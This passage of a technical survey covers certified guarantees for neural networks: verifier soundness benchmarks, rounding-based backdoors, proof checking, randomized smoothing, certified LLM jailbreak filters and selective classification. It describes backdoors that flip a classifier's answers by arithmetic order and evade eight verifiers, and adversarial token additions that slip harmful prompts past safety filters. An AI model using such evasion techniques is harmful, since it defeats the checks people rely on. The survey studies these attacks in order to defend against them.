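A better test needs properties that are known to be false and that attacks fail to disprove. An attack is a quick search that follows the slope of the network's scores towards a wrong answer. Most verifiers run one first, and if it succeeds, they answer "unsafe" and never run the code that produces proofs. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to fail at chosen points that attacks would miss.

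Their data are random points with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates, each with one of two random labels, and the property is local robustness within a box around the point. In half of the boxes they planted a counterexample close to a random corner. (A box in 25 dimensions has more than 33 million corners.) Training then minimised the sum of two penalties. For each planted point, the planting penalty is

max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01),

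where s_right and s_wrong are the network's scores there for the right and the wrong label. The penalty disappears once the wrong label leads by a margin of 0.01. Cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classifiers, would keep rewarding a larger lead, which makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find. With the margin, the wrong answers stay in a tiny pocket. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs that the network gets right.

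The other penalty comes from adversarial training. In each pass through the data, an attack searches for the worst input in every box, and the network learns to classify that input correctly. This conflicts with the planting penalty, and at first the training made no lasting progress, because learning to resist the latest attack undid the resistance to earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues solved this with a sliding window, keeping the attack inputs from the last 300 passes and training on all of them together.

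In four test settings, the margin raised the average number of counterexamples that stayed hidden from at most 1.2 out of ten to at least 5.8. With a window of one or ten passes, none stayed hidden.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues ran much stronger attacks, one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample that the attacks found. Of the 260 planted in 26 networks, 206 remained. The benchmark also contains 260 ordinary instances, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

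### Which verifiers failed

Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per instance. A claimed proof for any of the 206 instances is a false certificate.

| Verifier | Where it failed | False certificates there |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | two networks with average pooling | 10 of 10 when splitting on neurons, 7 of 10 when splitting on inputs |
| NeuralSAT | the same two networks | 10 of 10 when splitting on neurons, 4 of 10 when splitting on inputs |
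| Marabou (2023 version) | one network with tanh units, both vision transformers | 29 of 30 |
| Marabou (2024 version) | nowhere, but it does not support the transformers | 0 |
| PyRAT | nowhere, but it does not support the transformers | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use a software library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. Average pooling slides a small window across an image and replaces the pixels in it with their mean. The library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width, and where this was false it silently returned wrong bounds. Anyone who had used one of these verifiers to check the other would have found them in agreement. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect Gurobi again, but the exact cause of its failures is unknown.

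A verifier can avoid issuing false certificates on SoundnessBench by abstaining, so a result with none is weaker evidence of soundness than it looks. PyRAT issued no false certificates for the networks with average pooling, but it also certified none of the ordinary instances for those networks.

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one experiment, they made the verifiers shrink the input box and their internal bounds. The planted points lie in the outermost 2% of the box, so shrinking it by 3% is enough to exclude them. Yet the first false certificate appeared only when the shrinkage reached between 26% and 50%, depending on the network. With less shrinkage, the verifiers presumably ran out of time before proving anything, so they abstained and the bug went undetected. SoundnessBench is good at finding gross errors, and it found real ones in leading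 tools, but it could easily miss a subtle one.

### Rounding

Developers can fix bugs like these once they know about them. Rounding is a harder problem, because it can make a certificate false even if the verifier has no bugs at all. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. In single precision, a common number format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, because the next number that the format can store is 16,777,218. Now consider

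1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216.

Adding from left to right gives 2, the exact answer. But a processor that starts from 16,777,216 and then adds the ones loses each one to rounding and ends up with 0. The order of addition often depends on the hardware, the software and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

A careful verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so that they enclose the exact answer. If it computes this example from left to right, no step needs rounding, so both bounds are 2. Another machine may produce 0, which lies outside them. Exact arithmetic would not help, since it also gives 2.

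*No Soundness in the Real World* uses such sums to build backdoors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity gave a handwritten-digit classifier an extra neuron that detects the order of addition and makes the network give wrong answers for some orders. On the same graphics processor with the same software, one of these networks was 98.11% accurate when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time. All eight verifiers they tested detected this backdoor, but all eight missed one that reacts to the precision of the arithmetic and another that reacts to rarer orders of addition. No machine in the study triggered the last of these.

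Somebody has to build these backdoors deliberately. In a network from a trusted developer, rounding should matter mainly where two scores are almost equal, but attackers can still exploit it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) also considers attackers who can only choose the network's inputs.

A verifier can avoid the problem by matching the deployed program's order, precision and rounding, provided that these never vary. Another solution is to build networks that never round, unlike those trained in the usual way. *Spec2Weights* (2026) gives a condition under which a single-precision network produces the same result as exact arithmetic, whatever the order of addition. For example, single precision can represent whole numbers up to 16,777,216 without rounding, so a network that only adds whole numbers never rounds if its totals stay small enough.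 One of the networks certified this way counts the hydrogen atoms in a molecule and has 127 weights.

### Counting wrong verdicts

Rounding also makes it hard to say which verdicts are wrong. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues came across counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They published the results under two rules. With zero tolerance, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property when the organisers ran it. The other rule also accepted counterexamples that fell short by up to a millionth. The number of incorrect results in the regular track changed a great deal:

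| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no incorrect results under either rule. The looser rule accepts more counterexamples, and each of them refutes every tool that claimed to have proved the same property. All of the increase came from such refutations. There were 433 more incorrect results under the looser rule, and the number of accepted proofs fell by exactly 433, while the number of counterexamples credited to each tool stayed the same. SobolBox, a tool based on sampling, lost 382 of its 1,122 accepted proofs.

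Neither column is an exact count of false certificates. If a counterexample falls short by less than a millionth, the property may be false, with rounding hiding the violation, and then zero tolerance misses a false certificate. Or the property may be true by a very small margin, and then the looser rule penalises a correct proof. The counts can also include claimed counterexamples that were missing or failed the check. Such a mistake wrongly labels a network unsafe, which is a nuisance but not a false certificate.

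For 2026, Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter procedure. The input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of the reference software. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any claimed proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample no longer counts against other tools' proofs. This protects correct proofs from near misses, but it also allows one tool to earn full points for proving a property and another for refuting it. Fixing the software version makes the verdicts reproducible, but the software still rounds, so a borderline verdict may still be wrong.

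Under these rules Agate had 955 incorrect results, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The other five tools had none. Agate's total is largely due to the bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, so it provides little evidence about false certificates. α,β-CROWN's one error came on a version of SoundnessBench that its own team had proposed. These numbers can't show whether verifiers have become more reliable since 2025, because the tools and benchmarks changed along with the rules. For some benchmarks, including SoundnessBench, the proposers know correct answers in advance, but the organisers have so far only said that they will explore using them in the scoring.

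### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check an "unsafe" answer by running the counterexample through the network. A "safe" answer usually comes with no evidence, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, and the tools that produce it have more than 20,000 lines of code. Proving such a tool correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) proved the correctness of the component of one verifier that divides up the input region, but not of the interchangeable routines that then examine the pieces.

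Alternatively, the verifier can write out a proof of each result, which a much simpler program then checks. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this approach for neural networks. The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's splits. For example, the small network from the previous section computes y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5 for x between −1 and 1. To prove that y is positive, we assume that y ≤ 0 and split at x = 0. When x ≤ 0, y = x + 1.5. Since x ≥ −1, this gives y ≥ 0.5, a contradiction. When x ≥ 0, y = 1.5, also a contradiction.

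For each leaf of the tree, the proof stores the multipliers to apply to the constraints before adding them up (here all 1). Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. The verifier may need a long search to find the tree and the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add, compare and confirm that the branches cover every case.

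This is still slow. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) tested a proof-producing verifier, also called PICID, on 180 ACAS Xu instances, of which 135 are safe. The verifier proved 110 of the 135 in about ten minutes each on average, using 16 processor cores and a limit of 90 minutes per instance. An independent checker, Carcara, needed another 17 minutes per proof and fully confirmed 98. Of the other 12 proofs, 11 exceeded the checker's time or memory limits and one had a gap. NeuralSAT proved all 135 in 76 seconds each on average, but its own checker took 47 minutes per proof and confirmed only 58. A user who requires a checked proof therefore gets certificates for at most 73% of these safe instances, while the fastest verifiers certify all of them within two minutes each.

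Much of the gap exists because the fastest verifiers rely on bounding methods whose results are hard to write out as detailed proofs. The proofs are also very long. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. There may be a limit to such savings. A counterexample is always short, but if every safe network also had a short proof of safety, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which few theorists expect.

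In return, the user gets abstentions in place of errors. On a benchmark of control systems, PICID wrongly answered "safe" for a property that Marabou had found to be false. PICID's proof had gaps at the doubtful steps, so a user who accepts only complete proofs would have treated the case as unknown. Carcara rejected two other proofs on that benchmark outright. The competition's organisers aim to make proofs compulsory for "safe" verdicts in the long term.

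Even a checked proof requires trust in several things, starting with the checker. Carcara uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than PICID, but nobody has formally verified it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic. A formally verified checker exists, but it doesn't support basic optimisations, so it is limited to small networks.

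The translation is probably a bigger worry. PICID's proofs begin only after the tool has turned the network and the property into equations. If it gets these equations wrong, the checker will confirm a valid proof about the wrong network or property. All 35 of NeuralSAT's incorrect results in 2023, for example, came from misreading constraints. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses this by using a single definition of the network, inside the proof assistant Lean, both to run and to verify it, but the fast routines that do the computing remain unverified.

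The equations also describe exact arithmetic, in which 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 is always 2. A network with a backdoor that depends on rounding could therefore have a complete and correct proof of its safety.

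## Randomized smoothing: certificates from sampling

Most of the verifiers in the last two sections work from a network's weights, and the largest network in the 2026 competition's regular track had 138 million parameters. Randomized smoothing needs only a network's outputs, so a larger network takes more computation to run but is no harder in principle to certify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) certified an image classifier with 305 million parameters, whose inputs first pass through a noise remover with another 552 million. However, the guarantee is statistical, and it applies to a different classifier from the one the developer trained.

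Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. Let f be any classifier and x an image. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value produces a noisy copy of x. The smoothed classifier, g, assigns to x whichever class f gives to the largest share of such copies. Nobody can compute these shares exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates them:

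1. It runs f on a few noisy copies, usually 100, and picks the most common class as its candidate.
2. It runs f on n new copies, usually 100,000, and counts the votes for the candidate. (Reusing the old copies would flatter the candidate, which may have led partly by luck.)
3. From the count it computes p, a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true share of the votes. The bound is too high with probability at most δ.
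4. If p is above one half, it certifies that g gives this class to every image within a distance R = σΦ⁻¹(p) of x. Otherwise it abstains.

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A bound of 84.1% gives a radius of σ, and 97.7% gives 2σ. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 can change one pixel value from black to white, or a thousand pixel values by 8/255 each.

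### Why the radius formula holds

Suppose f classifies a share p of the noisy copies of x as "cat". Moving x by a distance r moves the noisy copies with it, and we want to know how far the "cat" share can fall. In the worst case, f assigns other labels to the copies farthest in the direction of the move, where the move raises the probability density by the largest factor. The boundary between "cat" and the other labels is then a flat surface perpendicular to the move, so only position along that direction matters.

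Along that direction, the noise follows a bell curve, and the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. After a move of length r, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead of the new centre, so the share of samples classified as "cat" is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This share stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which means "cat" keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius, because the real f might be the worst case, though it usually isn't. In a version of their one-dimensional example with σ = 1, f could return "dog" between −0.66 and 0.66 and "cat" everywhere else. At x = 0, the noisy input falls in the "dog" interval 49% of the time, and at any other x it does so less often. So g returns "cat" everywhere, and no change to x can alter that. But at x = 0, where the share for "cat"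 is 51%, the formula certifies a radius of only 0.025.

### Samples, noise and δ

When all n samples agree, p equals δ^(1/n), which is the confidence bound for a run of clean trials turned around. Even a classifier that never wavers therefore gets only a limited radius. With δ = 0.001:

| Samples | Share of votes needed to avoid abstaining | Radius if every sample agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 1.5σ |
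| 1,000 | 55% | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 51.6% | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 50.5% | 3.8σ |

Certifying a radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 samples, all of them in agreement. When some samples disagree, adding more increases the radius even less. If 80% agree, 1,000 samples certify a radius of 0.70σ and 100,000 certify 0.83σ.

Reducing δ has a small effect on the radius by comparison. With 100,000 samples, cutting δ from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. That reduction may be worth accepting, since δ applies to each image separately. At δ = 0.001, a user who certifies 50,000 images could get up to 50 false certificates on average, and each rerun after an abstention adds another chance of a false certificate.

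The choice of σ matters most. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier got 67% of the test images right, and 49% were both right and certified at radius 0.5. None had a certificate at radius 1, because 3.8σ is only 0.95. At σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, but 19% of the images still had a certificate at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. (The paper's summary table credits the 19% to σ = 0.5. That can't be right, since σ = 0.5 certifies at most 1.9, and the detailed results in the appendix have it under σ = 1.)

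These figures count every abstention as a failure, just as the verification results count timeouts. *Robust Privacy* (2026) argues for this convention because leaving abstentions out would overstate the guarantee. In the paper's experiments on resistance to privacy attacks, however, the smoothed classifier must always return a label, because otherwise it could look secure merely by abstaining.

Someone who wants only g's answer, without a radius, can use a procedure that takes less computation and abstains when the two leading classes are too close. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the share of correct answers from 65% to 69% and the share of wrong ones from 23% to 30%, so most of the abstentions it removed became wrong answers.

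### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier g but deploys the original network f has no guarantee. f might misclassify x itself even if it classifies most of the noisy copies correctly. For the certificate to apply, the deployed system has to run the network on many noisy copies of every image and take a vote, which requires a hundred or more runs instead of one.

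That vote is also only an estimate of g. It can return a different class from g, with probability at most δ per image, or it can be too close to decide. An image near the edge of the certified radius may split the vote almost evenly, and then the deployed system will probably abstain. The certificate rules out a change of label, subject to δ, but does not guarantee an answer. The certified label may also be wrong, as with local robustness in the verification competition.

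### Denoisers and the best ImageNet results

Networks trained on clean photographs do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues had to train theirs on noisy images. In 2020, Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. Carlini and colleagues improved on this in 2022 by using a single step of a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, as the denoiser. None of this needs new theory, because the radius formula holds for any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

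When the noise is strong, the denoiser can mistakenly output a clean-looking picture of something slightly different. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for noise that made these mistakes as damaging as possible and trained the classifier on the results. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images that each method classified correctly and certified, using the best σ for each radius. The figures for Carlini's method come from the same paper.

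| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Diffusion denoiser, ready-made classifier | Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 62 | 68 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 54 | 59 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 40 | 49 | 56 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 30 | 39 | 40 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 13 | 22 | 29 |

The gain since 2019 is clearly real, but the ranking of the newer methods is less certain because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images. With that sample size, a figure like 74% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

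Sun and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off over σ by choosing it separately for each image. Doing this naively is unsound because the radius formula assumes that σ stays the same, and a slightly altered image might get a different σ. They proved that σ only has to stay the same within the certified region. Their system therefore uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify the choice, and another to certify the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two steps split δ. Certification takes 60% longer than with a fixed σ. At most radii, the method beats earlier ones that adapt σ, but on ImageNet a fixed σ of 0.5 did better at every radius from 0.5 to 1.5 (for example, 64.4% against 60.6% at radius 0.5).

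Much of the work in 2026 is about reducing the computation that certification takes. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images with the 2019 method at over 1,500 GPU hours, and tries to predict the radius without sampling afresh for each image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers certificates that take less computation and have a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over inputs rather than for each input separately.

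*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the input. On CIFAR-10, it reports 84.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3, while an earlier method with the same type of noise falls from 55.7% to 6.4%. The newer method gets these results by passing the noise through a locally linearised version of the network. A guarantee for the linearised network applies to the real one only if someone bounds the difference between them, so I would not put these figures in the same table as the others.

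### The dimension barrier

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies a ball, whereas the verification competition mostly uses boxes, in which every pixel value may change by up to ε. If all d values change by ε, the image moves a distance of ε√d. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. Covering a change of 2/255 in every value requires a radius of 3.04. Covering 8/255 requires a radius of 12.2, which needs a σ of 3.2 even when all 100,000 samples agree. That σ is more than three times the whole range from black to white. A radius of 1 covers a change of only about two thirds of one colour step in every value.

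A better calculation cannot fix this. No larger ball can be certified from the vote alone, so no box whose corners extend outside the ball can be either.

Resolution is only part of the problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise, since averaging neighbouring pixels removes some of it. Enlarging a picture fourfold in each direction multiplies √d by four, but averaging blocks of 16 pixels also divides the noise by four. If σ can also grow fourfold, the guarantee per pixel stays the same. But σ still has to be large compared with ε, and at σ = 1 the 2019 classifier was already wrong more often than right.

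CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so smoothed classifiers can be compared directly with the networks that Kaulen trained for easy verification. A change of 2/255 per value corresponds to a radius of 0.43. The best smoothed classifier in Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison certified 63.4% of images at radius 0.5, close to the 66% that α,β-CROWN certified for Kaulen's best network. A change of 8/255 corresponds to a radius of 1.74. No method in Sun and colleagues' main comparison certified more than 9% at radius 1.75, compared with 35% for Kaulen's network. Classifiers tuned for large radii would narrow the gap, but deterministic verification looks like the better tool for per-pixel changes of this size, at least on networks small enough for it.

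### Erase-and-check for harmful prompts

Gaussian noise makes no sense for text, but a certifier can delete tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) starts with a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. An attacker could add a string of tokens to a harmful prompt so that the filter no longer detects it. The paper's procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on the versions of it with the last 1, 2, ..., d tokens erased. If the filter flags any of them, the procedure labels the original prompt harmful.

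If the addition is at most d tokens long, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt. So whenever the filter flags the original as harmful, erase-and-check also flags every such extension of it. This guarantee needs no vote and, with a deterministic filter, no δ. The certificate only needs to cover harmful prompts, since hardly anyone would disguise a harmless prompt as a harmful one, so one flagged version is enough to flag the whole prompt.

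The guarantee depends on how well the filter detects unaltered harmful prompts, so Kumar and colleagues get certified detection rates by running the filter on those prompts. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on the 520 prompts of AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 test prompts from the same set. (With no misses in 120 trials, the miss rate for prompts of that kind is below 2.5% at 95% confidence.) The certificate does not apply if somebody rewords a harmful prompt instead of adding to it.

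The number of checks depends on where the extra tokens may go. If they may only be added at the end, allowing for up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks. If they may appear as one block anywhere, the number of checks grows with the length of the prompt times the maximum number of added tokens. If they may be scattered, it grows much faster: a prompt of 30 tokens has 768,211 versions with between one and six tokens missing. With DistilBERT, allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.3 seconds for a block of 30. Kumar and colleagues also found that checking a random 30% of the versions with shortened endings caught over 90% of the altered prompts they tested, but this shortcut provides no certificate.

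Every extra check is also another chance of a false alarm. Erasing the end of "How do I kill a frozen process?" leaves "How do I kill", which an oversensitive filter may flag as harmful. A false alarm has the same effect as an abstention, since the harmless prompt gets no certificate and the user presumably gets a refusal. With d = 20 and additions only at the end, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. When the block could be anywhere, Llama 2 became so much slower and less accurate that Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens. DistilBERT, whose training data included shortened harmless prompts, still passed 98.3% (118 of 120) at 30 tokens. But ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, and real users may well write longer and stranger ones.

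### Voting on altered prompts

Other defences stay closer to smoothing and take a vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a certificate for one of these, SmoothLLM, which changes random characters. The certificate assumes that once at least k characters of an adversarial addition have changed, the addition still works with probability at most ε. Developers can measure ε for the additions they know about but have to guess it for the rest, so the guarantee has only argued soundness, even if the formula that uses ε is exact.

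*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) avoids that assumption. It keeps a random subset of the meaningful tokens in each copy, takes a vote, and answers "safe", "harmful" or "abstain", with a certified number of token edits. Suppose that a prompt has 50 such tokens and each copy keeps ten. If somebody edits three tokens, a copy contains none of them with probability

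(40 × 39 × 38)/(50 × 49 × 48) = 50.4%.

The edits can affect only the other 49.6% of copies, so a verdict with more than 99.6% of the votes cannot change. With four edits, more than half of the copies could change, so no majority is large enough to guarantee the verdict. Keeping fewer tokens would raise the limit on edits, but if the classifier receives only five words out of 50, they will often show little of what the prompt is about.

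### Domain certification

These methods all assess the prompt or count changes to it. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) instead bounds the probability of a given response, whatever the prompt. The goal is to keep a chatbot on topic, so that a medical assistant, for example, does not help with tax fraud.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. A capable language model L reads the prompt x and proposes a response y. A small guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted topic, computes how probable y is without seeing the prompt. If y has N tokens, VALID accepts it when

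L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where k is a threshold that the developer sets. Otherwise L proposes another response, and after T rejections the system abstains.

With T = 1, the guarantee follows almost immediately. The system returns y only if the inequality holds, in which case the probability of returning y is at most the right-hand side. If the inequality fails, that probability is zero. Allowing T attempts multiplies the bound by at most T. Since G does not take the prompt as input, no prompt can raise the bound.

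For example, if k = 5 and a response has 20 tokens, 2^(kN) is about 10^30. If G gives an off-topic response an average probability of 1/1,000 per token, then G(y) is 10^−60, and no prompt can make L produce that response with a probability above about 10^−30. For a 20-token medical answer that averages 1/10 per token, G(y) is 10^−20. The bound is then far above 1, so it doesn't restrict L.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. With k set to reject 10% of on-topic text, at least 95% of the off-topic samples had a bound below 10^−10. For the medical system, achieving a bound of 10^−5 on every response in an off-topic test set required rejecting 15% of on-topic responses. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at 10^−5 and 47.7% at 10^−10, because VALID rejected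 more correct answers as the bound tightened.

The small numbers are easy to misread because each one bounds the probability of a single response. Emde and colleagues imagine an operator who handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one response from a forbidden list per year, and they recommend a bound of about 10^−9. This is about right for a list with one entry, but with 1,000 entries, each at its bound, forbidden responses could appear about 300 times a year. Nobody can list every off-topic response, either. For all off-topic responses of 20 tokens together, the bound in the example is 10^30 times the total probability that G gives them. It is informative only if that total is below 10^−30, which no feasible amount of sampling could confirm.

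Staying on topic is also a weaker property than being right. Emde and colleagues note that G may be unable to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so VALID could accept bad medical advice from a medical system. In their example of a tax chatbot, "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns, but VALID may also accept it when a user asks how often to shower, because G does not take the question as input.

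## Selective classification: a guaranteed error rate on the answered cases

A selective classifier answers some cases and abstains on the rest. Its guarantee limits the error rate among the answered cases, though any single answer may still be wrong. This is a guarantee about correctness, which certifying an answer as robust or on-topic does not provide.

### When abstaining is worth it

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for a classifier that has the exact probability of every label. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a penalty of c, which reflects the burden of using the fallback, such as a doctor's time. If the most likely label has probability p, answering has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should abstain when 1 − p is greater than c. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026)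 summarises this rule as a confidence threshold set by the penalty for abstaining. With c = 0.1, the classifier answers when p is at least 90%. The 93.75% threshold in the verification competition is the same rule with c = 1/16.

Real classifiers only estimate their probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. The costs can be just as hard to determine, such as the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares Chow's approach with two alternatives that don't require a cost for abstaining. The user either sets a target risk and asks for the highest coverage that meets it, or sets a coverage and asks for the lowest risk.

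Risk here means selective risk, the share of answered cases that the classifier gets wrong. Plotting it against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. Suppose a classifier labels ten images and, ranked from most to least confident, its sixth, ninth and tenth labels are wrong. If it answers only the top five, its risk is zero. At six answers the risk is 1/6, or 17%, at eight it is 12.5%, and at ten it is 30%. The curve usually rises with coverage, but it can also fall, as it does here between six and eight answers, which complicates some of the guarantees below.

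### Learners that never err

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, required a risk of exactly zero. They call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces says "yes" or "no" only when that answer is correct, and otherwise says "I don't know". Because a program that always says "I don't know" meets this definition, they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program abstains on at most a small fraction of inputs. Their learner depends on a teacher who breaks a concept into simple steps. For each step, it keeps every formula that fits the examples and answers only when all those formulas agree. In their example of learning who counts as a dependent for income tax, "I don't know" is an acceptable answer for a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter.

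*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies this strategy in general. The learner starts with a class of candidate rules, discards every rule that gets a training example wrong, and answers only where all the remaining rules agree. If the true rule is in the class, the learner never discards it, so a unanimous answer is always right. No strategy that guarantees zero error can answer more, because when two remaining rules disagree about an input, either could be the true one, and any answer might be wrong.

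The threshold systems from Agarwal's trilemma show how much abstention this requires in an easy case. The label is 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise, and the learner gets n labelled inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The examples show only that θ lies between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, so the learner abstains in that gap. The n inputs cut the interval into n + 1 pieces with an average length of 1/(n + 1), but a longer piece is more likely to contain θ, so the piece containing it averages about 2/(n + 1). With 99 examples, the learner therefore abstains on about 2% of new inputs and gets all the others right. If it instead placed θ in the middle of the gap and answered everything, it would be wrong about 0.5% of the time. Removing those errors therefore means abstaining on about four times as many cases.

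Most problems are much less favourable. For a class of N rules and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, a coverage of at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

With 100 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the coverage guarantee is 92.8%. Under the same conditions, an ordinary learner that answers everything has an error rate below 0.8%, because its bound contains ln N where the coverage bound contains N ln 2. With 2,000 rules, the ordinary learner's limit rises only to 1.1%, but the coverage guarantee falls to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the coverage bound is close to the best possible in the worst case.

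For an infinite class, coverage can be zero. In their example, the inputs lie on two circular arcs that bulge towards each other, and the rules are straight lines. However many training points the learner has, some line separates them correctly but puts a new point on the wrong side, so the learner always abstains. Data that follow a mixture of bell curves allow some coverage, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features d grows. The guarantee depends on how many of the m training examples are needed to determine the surviving rules, and the bound on that number is proportional to (ln m)^d. For a million examples, (ln m)^d is about 190 with two features and 250 billion with ten.

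Noisy labels break this argument, because one mislabelled example can eliminate the true rule, and agreement among the remaining rules then no longer guarantees a correct answer. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore require only that the classifier match the best rule in the class on the cases it answers. Even this requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on noisy data, which is so hard to compute that they approximate it.

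### A target risk for neural networks

For neural networks, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave up both zero error and the assumption that some candidate rule is true. They take a finished classifier and a confidence score, such as the highest probability that the network gives to any class. The user chooses a target risk α and supplies a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that played no part in training. The algorithm then searches for a threshold:

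1. It sorts the m calibration examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle.
2. It counts the errors among the examples above the threshold and computes an upper confidence bound on the selective risk.
3. If the bound is below α, it tries a lower threshold, which answers more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one.
4. It repeats this about log₂ m times, halving the range at each step.

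The steps share δ equally, so the probability that any of their bounds fails should be at most δ. The score can be any number that ranks the cases. A bad ranking reduces coverage but does not invalidate the bound.

The main result in 2017 was a top-5 error of 2% on ImageNet, guaranteed with 99.9% confidence, at almost 60% coverage. Top-5 error counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. When only the top guess counted, the same network covered 26% of images at a target error of 2%, 49% at 5% and 65% at 10%.

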